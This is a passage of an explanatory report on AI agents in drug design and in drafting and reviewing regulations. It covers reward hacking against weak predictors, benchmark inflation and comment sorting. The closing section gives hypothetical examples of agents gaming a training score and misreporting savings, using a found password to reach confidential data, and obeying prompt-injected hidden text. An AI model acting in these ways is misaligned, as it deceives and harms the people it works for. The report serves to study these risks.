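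An agent that designs new molecules is more exposed to this than software that searches a fixed list, because it can keep adjusting its designs towards whatever the predictor overrates. Medina and Janet (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models*, measured the effect at the drug company AstraZeneca. They used a program that generates molecules and adjusts itself to get higher scores. Its predictor, trained on only 800 molecules, estimated how well a molecule blocks EGFR, a protein that several cancer drugs target. They treated the estimates of a stronger model, trained on about 36,000 molecules, as the true values.

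The weaker predictor's estimates of activity rose strongly during the search, but the stronger model's estimates did not rise with them. The weaker predictor overestimated activity by about 0.9 units on average, or about an eightfold error in potency on the training data's logarithmic scale, and the gap widened as the search went on. When Medina and Janet accounted for the uncertainty of predictions, the share of predicted hits counted as true rose from 50% to 75%. The study included no laboratory tests, so "true" meant only that a computer model supported the prediction.

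In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) also designed molecules against EGFR. In an unrestricted search, the predicted properties improved, but the molecules ended up very different from any known EGFR drug. The researchers then rewarded a molecule only if it resembled something in the training data of every predictor. The restricted search produced molecules with a core typical of EGFR drugs, and one that was already an approved drug. This is reassuring about the predictions, but an agent that must stay close to known chemistry is less likely to find a new kind of medicine.

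### What the score leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate score measures only the properties its designers included. Most drug projects need a molecule with several properties, and designers often combine the scores for each using the geometric mean. Suppose a molecule scores 0.9 out of 1 for activity, 0.8 for stability in the body and 0.1 for crossing cell membranes. Its combined score is (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3), or about 0.42, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.6. The geometric mean penalises a serious weakness in any listed property, but a weakness in an unlisted property doesn't affect the score. Yoshizawa and colleagues scored activity, stability and membrane crossing, which was enough to demonstrate their method, but a toxic molecule could still have received the maximum score.

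Optimisation can also worsen a property that the objective leaves out. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* gives the example of a program whose objective includes a docking score. The program may attach long, flexible chains to a molecule because they touch more of the protein. This raises the docking score, but the molecule becomes harder to make and less able to pass through membranes. The first molecules in the rentosertib project had a milder form of this problem.

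Adding the missing properties helps. *Fairness Definitions and Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that several recent systems include predictions of toxicity and of how the body absorbs and breaks down a molecule. But each added prediction has errors, and a search will favour molecules whose toxicity the model underestimates. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* suggests using docking as a separate filter after another method has generated the molecules. An independent check is harder to exploit because the agent hasn't been optimising against it throughout the search.

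Some groups of patients can be missing from the data as well. If the tissue samples behind a ranking of targets came mostly from older men, an agent could overlook a target that matters more in young women. A model of how the liver clears drugs could be wrong for people with an uncommon version of a liver enzyme. There is little evidence that this has harmed anyone. In all the studies that the fairness review covers, programs optimised molecular properties or fit to a target, and information about the disease came in only indirectly, through prediction models and benchmarks. Such studies can't show which patients a drug would help or harm, and clinical evidence is scarce.

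### False results that other researchers build on

Agents can also produce wrong findings, which can spread further than a bad molecule. If a person had not reanalysed Robin's data on eye cells, the agent's estimate of the drug's effect, which was much higher than the person's, could have entered the literature, where other agents would read it when choosing experiments.

*Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, warns that governments could base policy on erroneous AI results. It also warns of responsibility gaps, where no person clearly answers for a mistake. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a design may fail because of an error in generating molecules, choosing tools, scoring, planning or converting a molecule between file formats. A scientist who signs off on the result can't trace the fault without a record of each step.

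Benchmarks can mislead companies about the agents themselves. In *What Are LLM Agents Actually Learning on Low-Budget Molecular Optimization Benchmarks?*, Qin, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 23 standard design tasks, allowing it 50 scored molecules per task. In the normal set-up, the agent gets the task's name and known molecules, some of which are nearly the answer.

| Method | Total score |
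|---|---|
| Agent with task names and known molecules | 14.44 |
| Fixed procedure that submits the known molecules and small variations, with no language model | 12.16 |
| Older design program, REINVENT | 7.06 |
| Agent without the names and known molecules | 4.85 |

The fixed procedure reached 84% of the agent's score, so most of the agent's score is weak evidence that it can design anything new. On a separate docking test, making random small changes to a starting molecule beat the agent on docking and on the combined score, but not on drug-likeness. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, and newer models may do better. A differently built agent scored 7.39 without any of the clues, slightly more than REINVENT, so language models can contribute to the design even without clues. *How Evaluation Choices Distort the Outcome of Generative Drug Discovery* (2025) found that the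 number of molecules each design program generates can systematically bias comparisons between programs.

Nobody seems to have counted how often agents produce false findings in drug research, or how often other people act on them. Human scientists also publish results that others can't reproduce, but the number of findings matters as much as the error rate. An agent that is wrong half as often as a human team but reports ten times as many findings would still produce five times as many false ones.

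### How agents could steer money towards well-studied diseases

A company that lets an agent recommend projects also lets it influence which diseases get attention. The fairness review concludes that the choice of scoring function strongly affects which disease areas design programs cover. One reason is that some diseases have much more data for training predictors. Medina and Janet could train a good predictor for EGFR because chemists had already measured tens of thousands of molecules against it. A predictor trained on only 800 molecules misled the search, and a neglected disease may not have even that many measured molecules.

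The selection formula shows how this could affect funding. Suppose true values have a variance of 1 for each of two targets, but the error variance is 0.25 for the well-studied target and 4 for the neglected one. A molecule that scores 3 has an average true value of 2.4 against the well-studied target and only 0.6 against the neglected one, so an agent that corrects properly for error will recommend the well-studied target. That may be the right advice for a single project, but if every company follows it, nobody collects the data that would make the neglected target easier to judge. Penalising uncertainty protects a company from inflated scores, but it also makes the agent favour well-studied targets more strongly.

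A principal can use the mandate to counteract an agent's bias toward well-studied diseases. Insilico's scientists filtered their list of targets for novelty, and a public funder could reserve part of its budget for diseases with little data. AI may also make some neglected projects cheaper, for example by finding new uses for existing drugs. So far, the concern about bias is based on how scoring works and which diseases appear in research papers. To show that agents have shifted spending, researchers would need to compare companies' portfolios before and after the companies began using agents.

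### What synthesis, trials and manufacture catch

For ordinary medicines, a bad design usually can't get far, because it has to pass the same approval process as any other drug and a manufacturer has to be able to produce it consistently. In the large search by Rachman and colleagues, the supplier made 290 of the 327 molecules ordered, and binding tests eliminated most of those. In the small search, eight molecules looked active at first, but a follow-up test showed that two of them formed clumps that can imitate a real effect. AI-discovered drugs also fail in phase II at an ordinary rate, which suggests that trials stop weak candidates whatever their origin.

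But each stage of testing is more expensive than the last. A false positive that fails in a dish wastes one synthesis, but one that fails in phase II wastes years and exposes patients to a drug that doesn't help them. Trials also miss rare harms. If all 320 patients in rentosertib's phase III trial took the drug, a side effect that affects one person in 1,000 would have only about a 27% chance of appearing even once. This is true for any new medicine, but it matters more if agents lead chemists towards unfamiliar kinds of molecules. And trials can't correct omissions, such as a treatment that nobody developed because its target scored poorly.

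### Misuse by people who seek no approval

Clinical trials and drug approval would offer no protection against deliberate harm, because someone intending it would not ask a regulator for permission. A design program searches for whatever its objective rewards, and researchers warned in 2022 that someone could set that objective to favour harmful molecules. The remaining obstacles are practical, such as obtaining materials and equipment and having the skill to use them. Their strength depends partly on whether AI makes laboratory work easier for people without training.

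Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model part of the process of producing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language models with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

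The result is evidence against a very large effect, but too few people in either group finished for it to count against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without language models and 40% with them. An analysis they added afterwards pooled the tasks and estimated that language models multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further through the intermediate steps, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. Both groups still rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

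The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt would be, since the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But it may also understate the risk, because the participants were novices with four hours of training in using language models, and the models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. It also provides little information about trained scientists, who can recognise a wrong answer and already have the manual skills the novices lacked.

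Developers make their own judgements about the risk from more capable users. They set thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards, and assess whether their models have crossed them. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced groups seeking to cause harm. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its own threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A model can therefore increase the risk while remaining below a developer's threshold.

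## How AI is used to draft laws and regulations, and whose views the drafts carry

Unlike a drug company testing a molecule, a government has no comparable way to test a regulation before people have to obey it, so it relies on officials, lawyers, members of the public and, if someone sues, judges to review the text. AI models now write some of the text these people review and summarise some of the public's comments.

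### How the United States makes a regulation

Congress often sets a broad goal and leaves the details to an agency. For example, it might require freight trains to be safe and let the Department of Transportation decide how fast a train carrying chlorine may travel. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the default procedure for such decisions, known as notice and comment. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) describes the main steps.

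The agency publishes a proposed rule, which contains the text that would bind people and usually a much longer explanation, called the preamble. For major rules, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the draft before it is published. Anyone can then comment on the proposal, and some proposals attract millions of comments. The agency has to consider the comments, respond to them and publish a final rule with a detailed justification, so final rules often run to hundreds of pages. People harmed by the rule can challenge it in court.

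Judges strike down rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". They check whether the agency's decision was reasonable and reasonably explained, not whether it was the best policy. Suppose the department sets a limit of 40 miles per hour for chlorine trains. Under the Supreme Court's test, judges could strike down the rule if the department chose that number to protect one railway's profits when Congress cared only about safety, if it never considered that shippers might switch to lorries, or if its own crash data supported a limit of 30. They could also strike it down if the explanation was too implausible to pass as a difference of expert opinion. Judges look for the reasons in the preamble, so an error there can lead them to strike down a rule whose binding text is sound.

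| Stage | What the agency does | How AI can take part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a subject | Decides which problem to address or which old rule to change | Searches existing rules for ones to cut or revise |
| Proposal | Writes the rule and its preamble | Drafts either or both |
| Comments | Collects and reads what the public sends | Sorts comments by subject and stance, and helps outsiders write them |
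| Final rule | Answers the comments and gives its reasons | Drafts the answers and the revised text |
| Court review | Defends the rule with the reasons it published | Has no direct part, though judges examine any reasons it drafted |

### The Transportation Department's plan to draft with Gemini

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to write regulations with Gemini, Google's AI model. The report draws on department records, meeting notes and interviews with six employees. At a demonstration the previous month, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work of writing a rule. He asked the audience for a topic and typed in keywords, and Gemini returned a document that resembled a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the legally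 binding part of a rule.

Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told a meeting in January that getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days, although writing and revising a complex rule can take months or years. According to the notes, Zerzan said the department wanted rules that were "good enough" and didn't need them to be perfect or even very good.

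The 20 minutes covers only writing the text. The 30 days would also have to cover legal analysis, estimates of costs and benefits, and checking what Gemini wrote, which probably take up much more of an ordinary rulemaking than the writing does. The department also had fewer people to do this work, after a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since the start of President Trump's second term.

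Formally, this was drafting for approval, because staff would finish and correct Gemini's text. Some employees feared that their job would shrink to proofreading. The presenter had dismissed most of the content of preambles as "word salad", according to one of them, and seemed unconcerned about invented facts because staff would catch them. An official at the department's transit agency predicted that people would eventually just monitor AI systems as they dealt with each other. AI would then be making the decisions, regardless of the formal procedure.

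The report is limited as evidence because much of it rests on what anonymous employees remember and the department did not respond to ProPublica. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted Zerzan's claim that the department was leading a wider federal effort, and one of them suggested it was mostly marketing.

### What had come of the plan by late 2026

A staff member told ProPublica in January that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule, which was still unpublished. Later public statements were mostly about using AI to read comments. In July, Deputy Secretary Steven Bradbury said that AI was speeding up rulemaking by helping the department digest the tens of thousands of comments it gets on complex rules (Smith, 2026, *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI*). The department's published plans mention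 an agent that categorises comments and detects their sentiment, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (SEJ, 2026), an extract from a Bloomberg report.

Outsiders cannot tell which of the department's rules, if any, Gemini drafted, or whether any of them met the 30-day target. The administrative lawyer Bridget Dooling writes that US agencies now use AI to write regulations but do not acknowledge it in specific rules. In her abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), she points out that this obstructs potential challengers, who would need to know that an agency had used AI in a rule before they could argue that it had misused it. The rule's text alone may not reveal whether AI was used.

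The clearest official result is the U.S. Department of Transportation's general AI policy (2026), which requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used for a final action document. That standard is stricter than "good enough" sounds. But the policy doesn't mention rule drafting or define a final action document, so it is unclear whether an employee must validate a proposed rule in the same way.

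The policy also classes AI output as high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect health and safety. A safety rule that Gemini mostly wrote could well qualify. The department's chief data and AI officer has to approve high-impact uses, except at the FAA, where the officer delegates approval.

Records of how a draft came about may be short-lived. The department will keep prompts and outputs for seven days and then delete them automatically, unless staff have moved them into an official recordkeeping system, as they must for anything that counts as a record. Comment periods commonly last 30 to 60 days. If nobody saved a prompt, it would be gone long before the first challenger asked what Gemini's instructions had been. (The policy carries the date 26 August 2026 but gives its effective date as "JULY XX, 2026", an error that a proofreader would have been expected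 to catch.)

### Sorting comments with AI

Governments have gone further with AI that sorts text than with AI that drafts it. In 2025, the UK government used a tool called Consult to group more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes. This took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the work, according to government figures reported in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The government estimates that using the tool widely could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year.

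Twenty-two hours is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. They must have checked the themes, a sample or both. That can be enough to find out what most people talked about, but it is a poor way to find the most important response.

Suppose a railway engineer writes that the brakes on one type of tank car fail in severe cold, so the proposed 40 mph limit is unsafe in winter. The tool files her comment with 3,000 others under "safety concerns" and reports in its summary that some respondents thought the limit was too high. If officials read a random sample of 1,000 of the 50,000 comments, they have a 2% chance of seeing hers. Yet under US law, her comment could decide a court case, because it raises an important aspect of the problem. By contrast, 10,000 identical letters may need only one answer, because notice and comment isn't a vote.

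Labels for support and opposition lose information in a similar way. SEJ reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. Someone who welcomes a rule's aim but shows that small clinics can't meet its deadline doesn't fit any of these labels well. Former officials warned Bloomberg that courts could overturn rules made with these tools, because agencies have to show reasoned decision-making and usually nobody can explain how a current AI system reached its conclusion.

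That warning is weaker when software only sorts the comments, because officials can still reason from the comments themselves. It is stronger when they read only a summary, because they miss whatever it leaves out. Stokel-Walker similarly argues that once officials use Consult's output for consequential decisions, the way it filters responses is part of the decision.

Tired staff or contractors sorting 50,000 responses will also skim and miss things. A tool that links every theme to the original comments, and separately lists comments that contain data or match no theme, might well find the engineer's letter more often than they would. In October 2026, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements in agency procedure, began a study of how agencies process comments. The study will cover algorithmic tools, according to The Legal 500's *The Administrative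 Conference Of The United States Seeks Input* (2026). The Conference's recommendations will not be binding.

Several parliaments use AI for comparable work inside the legislative process. The examples below come from Stokel-Walker's report.

| Institution | Task | Type of use |
|---|---|---|
| Italian Senate | Groups similar amendments and flags possible attempts to stall a bill | Sorting |
| Italian Chamber of Deputies | Summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards | Sorting and checking |
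| Brazilian Chamber of Deputies | Classifies legislative material and gives staff an internal chatbot | Sorting, with drafting possible |
| New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office | Wrote first drafts of notes explaining each clause, in a trial | Drafting |

In New Zealand's trial, AI was used to write the explanatory notes, while people wrote the law. This limits the damage an error can do, but a mistake in the notes could still cause harm because judges and citizens may use them to interpret a clause.

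### AI-written bills in the US Congress

Most bills in the US House of Representatives pass through the Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into precise legal text. Congressional staff and outside groups now send the office drafts written with Claude and ChatGPT. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico investigation for which a reporter interviewed eight current and former officials who had dealt with the office. One person who had advised the office on AI said its lawyers spend more time fixing these drafts than they would need to write the bills from scratch.

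That is one anonymous person's estimate, but there is a plausible reason for it. Many US bills consist of instructions for editing existing laws, such as replacing "thirty" with "sixty" in a particular subsection. If a model names the wrong subsection, the bill still reads well but changes the wrong law. A lawyer who starts from scratch asks the member what the bill should do and looks up the right provision, while one who receives a finished draft has to work out what the member wanted, check every reference and persuade the staff that their polished text doesn't do what they think.

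The office was busy before AI drafts arrived. It prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, nearly three times as many as members introduced. It has hired many more attorneys since 2019, but their average experience has fallen by 22%, and 58% of them have less than ten years of service. These figures don't isolate the effect of AI, but they suggest that AI drafts could cause trouble even if the average draft were fairly good, because members can now produce more of them without any increase in the number of people qualified to check them.

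Some legislators use AI earlier in the process. Monique Priestley, a member of Vermont's House of Representatives, used language models to compare how other states protect the data they hold. The comparison led her to a California law and a civil-liberties group she could consult about it, and then to her own bill. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that Priestley also asks models to suggest revisions, then runs her proposals past another person. She uses AI for advice and sometimes for drafting. She told McQue she didn't know how many colleagues were simply asking ChatGPT and using the answer.

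### Searching for rules to cut

Virginia has used AI mainly to find rules it could remove. In July 2025, Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a start-up founded that year, as part of an effort to reduce regulation by a third. The software scans existing regulations and guidance for possible cuts. Vulcan says the software can also propose new legal text with supporting citations, and that the US Department of Education is a customer.

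In Virginia, AI sorts the rules and makes recommendations. The governor made the most important policy choice, the target of one third, before any software had examined the rules. But because the target is numerical, it matters how the software defines a cut. Merging two paragraphs could count as one even if nobody's duties changed, and deleting one short sentence about water testing could remove a major protection.

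A bill in Congress would set up something similar for federal rules. The White House's budget office would run a yearly review with an AI tool, and each agency would decide whether to act on the tool's findings, according to FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review*. The bill's supporters say they don't want automatic cuts.

SweetREX, a tool created by an associate of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), would cover far more of the process. Skerry writes in *Trump’s AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process* that it could pick regulations to eliminate, draft the proposal, analyse the comments and draft the final rule, with human oversight left to the agency's discretion. An agency that chose not to oversee the tool would have delegated the decision to it. Skerry's organisation, Public Citizen, opposes the project, and she says it is unclear whether anyone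 has used the tool. Using the same model to propose a repeal and summarise the objections would be worrying even with careful oversight, because any consideration the model overlooked in the proposal may also be missing from the summary.

The United Arab Emirates has announced the broadest plan. In April 2025, its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, and the Financial Times reported that the government intended to use AI to write new laws and to review and amend existing ones. The system would combine laws with court judgments and data from public services, track the laws' effects and regularly suggest changes. The government expects it to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. As described, AI would draft laws and recommend changes, and people would still decide what to adopt. But the country's parliament is largely advisory, so fewer people outside the government could stop a bad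 draft than in the United States.

### A case in which ChatGPT in effect decided

The clearest example of government delegating decisions to AI concerns grants rather than regulations. In 2025, two DOGE staff members at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US agency that funds research and culture, pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each grant related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum because the museum wanted to be inclusive, and a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans because the massacre had affected civil rights. DOGE adopted all the labels and cancelled more than 1,400 grants.

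ChatGPT's formal role was only to sort, but no one reconsidered its labels, so they determined whether a museum or a film-maker kept the money. The people responsible still chose both the question ChatGPT was asked and the policy of cancelling whatever matched. Much of the harm came from the question, since ChatGPT did roughly what it was told.

In May 2026, a federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional. The government argued that the exchange with ChatGPT had only provided context for its decisions. The court held that the classifications were the government's own because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. The written exchange also helped the challengers because it documented the government's motive in unusual detail. Challengers to a regulation would have no such evidence if the agency had deleted its prompts.

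### Official reports with invented citations

Language models sometimes invent sources, and some of these have reached official documents. In May 2025, the news site NOTUS found that a children's health report from the White House's Make America Healthy Again commission cited several studies that did not exist. The White House blamed formatting problems and published a corrected version. It did not say AI was the cause, although some references contained markers typical of ChatGPT's output.

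The second case is better documented. Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. An academic at the University of Sydney noticed that Deloitte's report cited works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025, the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee but said that its findings and recommendations still stood.

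In both cases the suspected or confirmed use of AI was in drafting, and neither document was a law. A US agency would have more to lose from the same mistake, because a preamble that relies on a study nobody conducted offers a judge an easy reason to reject the rule. On the other hand, invented citations are among the easiest errors to find, since anyone can look up a title. A model that cites a real study for something it didn't find causes more trouble, because a reader has to open the study and understand it. (How often reviewers catch either kind is a separate question.)

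Deloitte said in its defence that the recommendations didn't depend on the missing works. If that is true, the citations were decorative, and readers were wrong to treat them as the reasons for the recommendations.

### How a model can steer a policy without anyone intending it

A draft with no factual errors can still push policy in a direction nobody chose, most simply when the model fills gaps in the request. Suppose an official asks for a rule that requires drone operators to report accidents, but doesn't specify which drones it covers or how soon operators must report. The model writes "250 grams" and "ten days", both of which appear in existing US drone rules. The official changes only what looks wrong, so the ten-day deadline stays, although no one has considered whether three days would help investigators or thirty would make compliance easier for small operators.

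Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that models trained on existing laws may tie new laws to past practice. This is often useful, because consistent deadlines and definitions make laws easier to follow, but it is a drawback when a new law is needed because the old approach failed.

The list of options can matter more than the numbers. Agencies usually have to consider alternatives to the rule they propose. If a model lists mandatory reports, voluntary reports and no change, the official will probably choose one of these and may never think of requiring insurance, which would give insurers a reason to collect the reports. Wording has a less obvious effect. "Operators will bear a reporting burden of 12 hours a year" and "investigators will learn why aircraft crash" can describe the same rule, but an official who reads only the first may weigh the rule's costs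 and benefits differently from one who reads only the second.

Models also tend to agree with the user. Priestley points out that a legislator is often building a case for something she already wants to pass, so a model that validates its user's opinions will supply arguments for it. The model then restates the official's own view more confidently and attaches evidence. This calls for a different remedy than a model that imposes its own views would. An official could ask the model for the strongest case against the proposal, or have someone who opposes it write a separate prompt.

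It is harder to establish whether models have political views of their own. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine language models' answers to American opinion poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups. None of the models closely matched any group. Models trained further with human feedback leaned towards the opinions of liberal, well-educated and well-off people, and the views of people over 65 were among the most poorly represented. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group only partly closed the gap.

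These were models from 2022 and earlier, and multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to how a model drafts policy. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that models' answers to a popular political test changed when researchers reworded the questions or let the models answer freely. A model's measured leaning therefore depends partly on how it is measured, and we can't infer from a poll score that a model will write stricter pollution limits.

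There is more direct evidence that a writing tool can influence its user. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Both their texts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards moved towards the assistant's position. An experienced official drafting in her own field would presumably be harder to sway than an online participant with a passing opinion. Still, the assistant influenced people through suggested wording, which a drafting model also gives officials.

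Governments can try to change a model's leanings when they buy it. The Transportation Department's AI policy cites a 2025 executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" and a White House memorandum on "unbiased AI principles". Removing an unintended slant would be worthwhile. But there is no neutral way for a draft to weigh a company's costs against a worker's safety, so a government that adjusts a model to its liking replaces the developer's judgement with its own. An elected government has a much better claim to make that judgement than the developer, provided it does so openly.

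### Mass-produced comments and persuasion

Outsiders can also distort a rule through public consultations. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments about its rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The culprits included a campaign funded by broadband companies and a college student who submitted millions of comments with ordinary software. They didn't need a language model, but many of the comments shared the same wording, which made the fraud easier to find.

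Language models remove that clue by wording each comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used a model much weaker than today's to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health programme for people on low incomes. He submitted them, and they made up more than half of all the comments received. People he surveyed did no better than guessing when they tried to tell them from human comments. He then told the agency what he had done, and it removed the comments.

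Such comments may contain sound arguments even when their authors are imaginary, and an agency that looks only for good arguments loses little besides time. The danger is greater where officials treat the number of comments as a measure of public opinion, which a tool that reports "62% opposed" encourages them to do. Stokel-Walker also suggests that foreign states could flood a consultation with plausible submissions and obscure the real ones. And because strangers write the text that the agency's software processes, a comment could contain a prompt injection like the one that won Pungas his prize in the negotiation contest, such as an instruction to label every similar comment as supportive.

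Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, suggests limiting each citizen to one comment. This would stop most flooding of consultations, but it requires identity checks, which would deter anyone afraid to criticise an employer or a government under their own name. It would also need exceptions for companies and charities, whose comments often contain the most data. Blocking AI-written comments would be worse, because it could exclude people who struggle with formal English and use a chatbot to explain a real problem with a rule. These are the people consultations most often miss.

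Persuasion could matter more than volume. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and persuading a member of the public to donate is different from persuading a specialist who has worked on rail safety for 20 years. But instead of persuading the specialist, a lobby group could use AI to persuade thousands of real people to submit comments, all of which would be authentic.

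### Whether officials have to hold the reasons

The most fundamental objection to AI drafting is that when a model writes the reasons for a regulation and an official signs them without thinking them through, nobody actually holds those reasons. A regulation limits what people may do, and they are entitled to reasons from someone who can defend them and whom they can hold responsible. This objection applies even if the reasons are good and there are no errors, hidden leanings or fake comments.

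Ascher derives this from the duties that agencies already have under US law to consider the relevant factors, respond to comments and keep an open mind on important questions. He argues that an agency can't fulfil these duties by rubber-stamping or proofreading a model's output, and has to confirm independently that the reasoning is complete and sound. That might take as much human work as an ordinary rulemaking, which would remove most of the promised savings. Ascher concedes that the courts have not tested the argument.

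An obvious reply is that if ministers and agency heads may adopt a lobbyist's wording, they should be allowed to adopt an AI model's. They rarely write their own rules. Staff do, and contractors or lobbyists sometimes supply the wording. Calo told McQue that interns aged about 20 write a lot of legislation and that AI might be an improvement on some of them. Dooling agrees that the public usually doesn't know who wrote what. US courts generally presume that officials have done their jobs properly (the "presumption of regularity"), so they seldom investigate how a rule was drafted.

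The comparison shows that authorship can't be what matters, but human and AI drafting still differ. When a minister's staff write a rule, one of them has usually weighed the alternatives and can answer questions about them. When a lobbyist writes one, officials can recognise the lobbyist's interest and discount it. An official can ask a model for an explanation and get a fluent one, but it may not describe how the model arrived at the text. Dooling worries that the presumption of regularity no longer makes sense, because it assumed that agencies controlled the writing of their rules. Contractors had already weakened that assumption, and she thinks AI destroys it.

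How far the objection applies therefore depends on what the official did before signing. Suppose she chose the 40-mile limit after reading the crash data and then asked Gemini to write up her reasons. She can defend the rule, and using Gemini saved time with little downside. Now suppose Gemini proposed both the limit and its justification, and she found them convincing. She may still have good reasons of her own if she examined the data and considered other limits, but not if she only checked the spelling. The published preamble could be identical in all three situations, so a judge or citizen can't tell from it which one occurred. For this reason, some of Dooling's colleagues in the debate want agencies to disclose their use of AI.

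The objection barely applies to AI that checks other people's drafts. In Estonia, a member of the public built a simple AI tool that looks for mistakes in legislation. It found a flaw in a gambling-tax law that officials and members of parliament had all missed. The flaw let online casinos avoid tax, which was costing the state about €2 million a month. The tool needed no authority, because anyone could read the clause and check whether the tool was right. Prime Minister Kristen Michal has since encouraged parliament to use AI to look for errors in bills. One success doesn't show how many false alarms such tools raise, but a false alarm in a draft only takes up some of a lawyer's time, while the missed error cost Estonia far more.

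Public trust may also depend on whether a government uses AI to find its mistakes or to write the reasons for its decisions. The first use could be easier to defend. In an August 2025 survey that Stokel-Walker cites, only 29% of people in Britain trusted their government to use AI accurately and fairly.

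## How agents go beyond or around their instructions

When ChatGPT flagged the whaling museum's grant, it did roughly what its users had asked. Agents can also do things that their principals never considered, or that their principals expressly prohibited. This can happen for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

### Why agents depart from their mandates

The simplest reason agents go beyond their instructions is that the mandate has a gap and the agent has to guess. Suppose a US transport agency asks an AI agent to gather accident data for a new rule but doesn't say whether it may contact companies. The agent e-mails the same questions to 200 railways without White House approval, which federal law generally requires before an agency puts identical questions to ten or more people or firms. The agency has therefore broken the law by accident. Adding a sentence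 to the mandate about contacting companies would probably prevent a repeat.

Clearer instructions help less when the problem comes from training. In specification gaming, a system achieves a goal as literally stated, or gets a high score, without doing what the principal wanted. If the developer's scoring program fails to detect a shortcut and gives it a high score, training reinforces the shortcut, and the model may use similar ones in later work.

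Suppose a developer trains a purchasing agent in simulated negotiations and scores it on the discount from the supplier's first quote. The agent could learn to inflate that quote. When a retailer uses it to buy a pallet of boxes that normally costs $90, the agent asks for next-day delivery, and the supplier quotes $110. The agent then drops the request and settles at $92. It reports a saving of $18, but the retailer has paid $2 more than the normal price. The agent learned this tactic in training, before the retailer used it, whereas a molecule search exploits a predictor's errors while it runs.

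An agent may also act outside its authorised scope by using access its principal never meant it to use. Suppose a drug company tells an agent to predict liver damage using only the company's own data. When the predictions stay poor, the agent finds an employee's password in an old file and uses it to read a partner firm's confidential trial results. The predictions improve, but the company has breached its contract with the partner. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of NormCyber, explains in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that such systems optimise for completing the task and don't reliably recognise limits that an employee would take for granted.

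In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in text the agent reads, as in the MIT negotiation competition. For example, a supplier could add a line to a price list, in white type on a white background, saying that the buyer's lawyers have approved automatic renewal for three years. A person wouldn't see the line, but an agent could read it and might accept the renewal clause.

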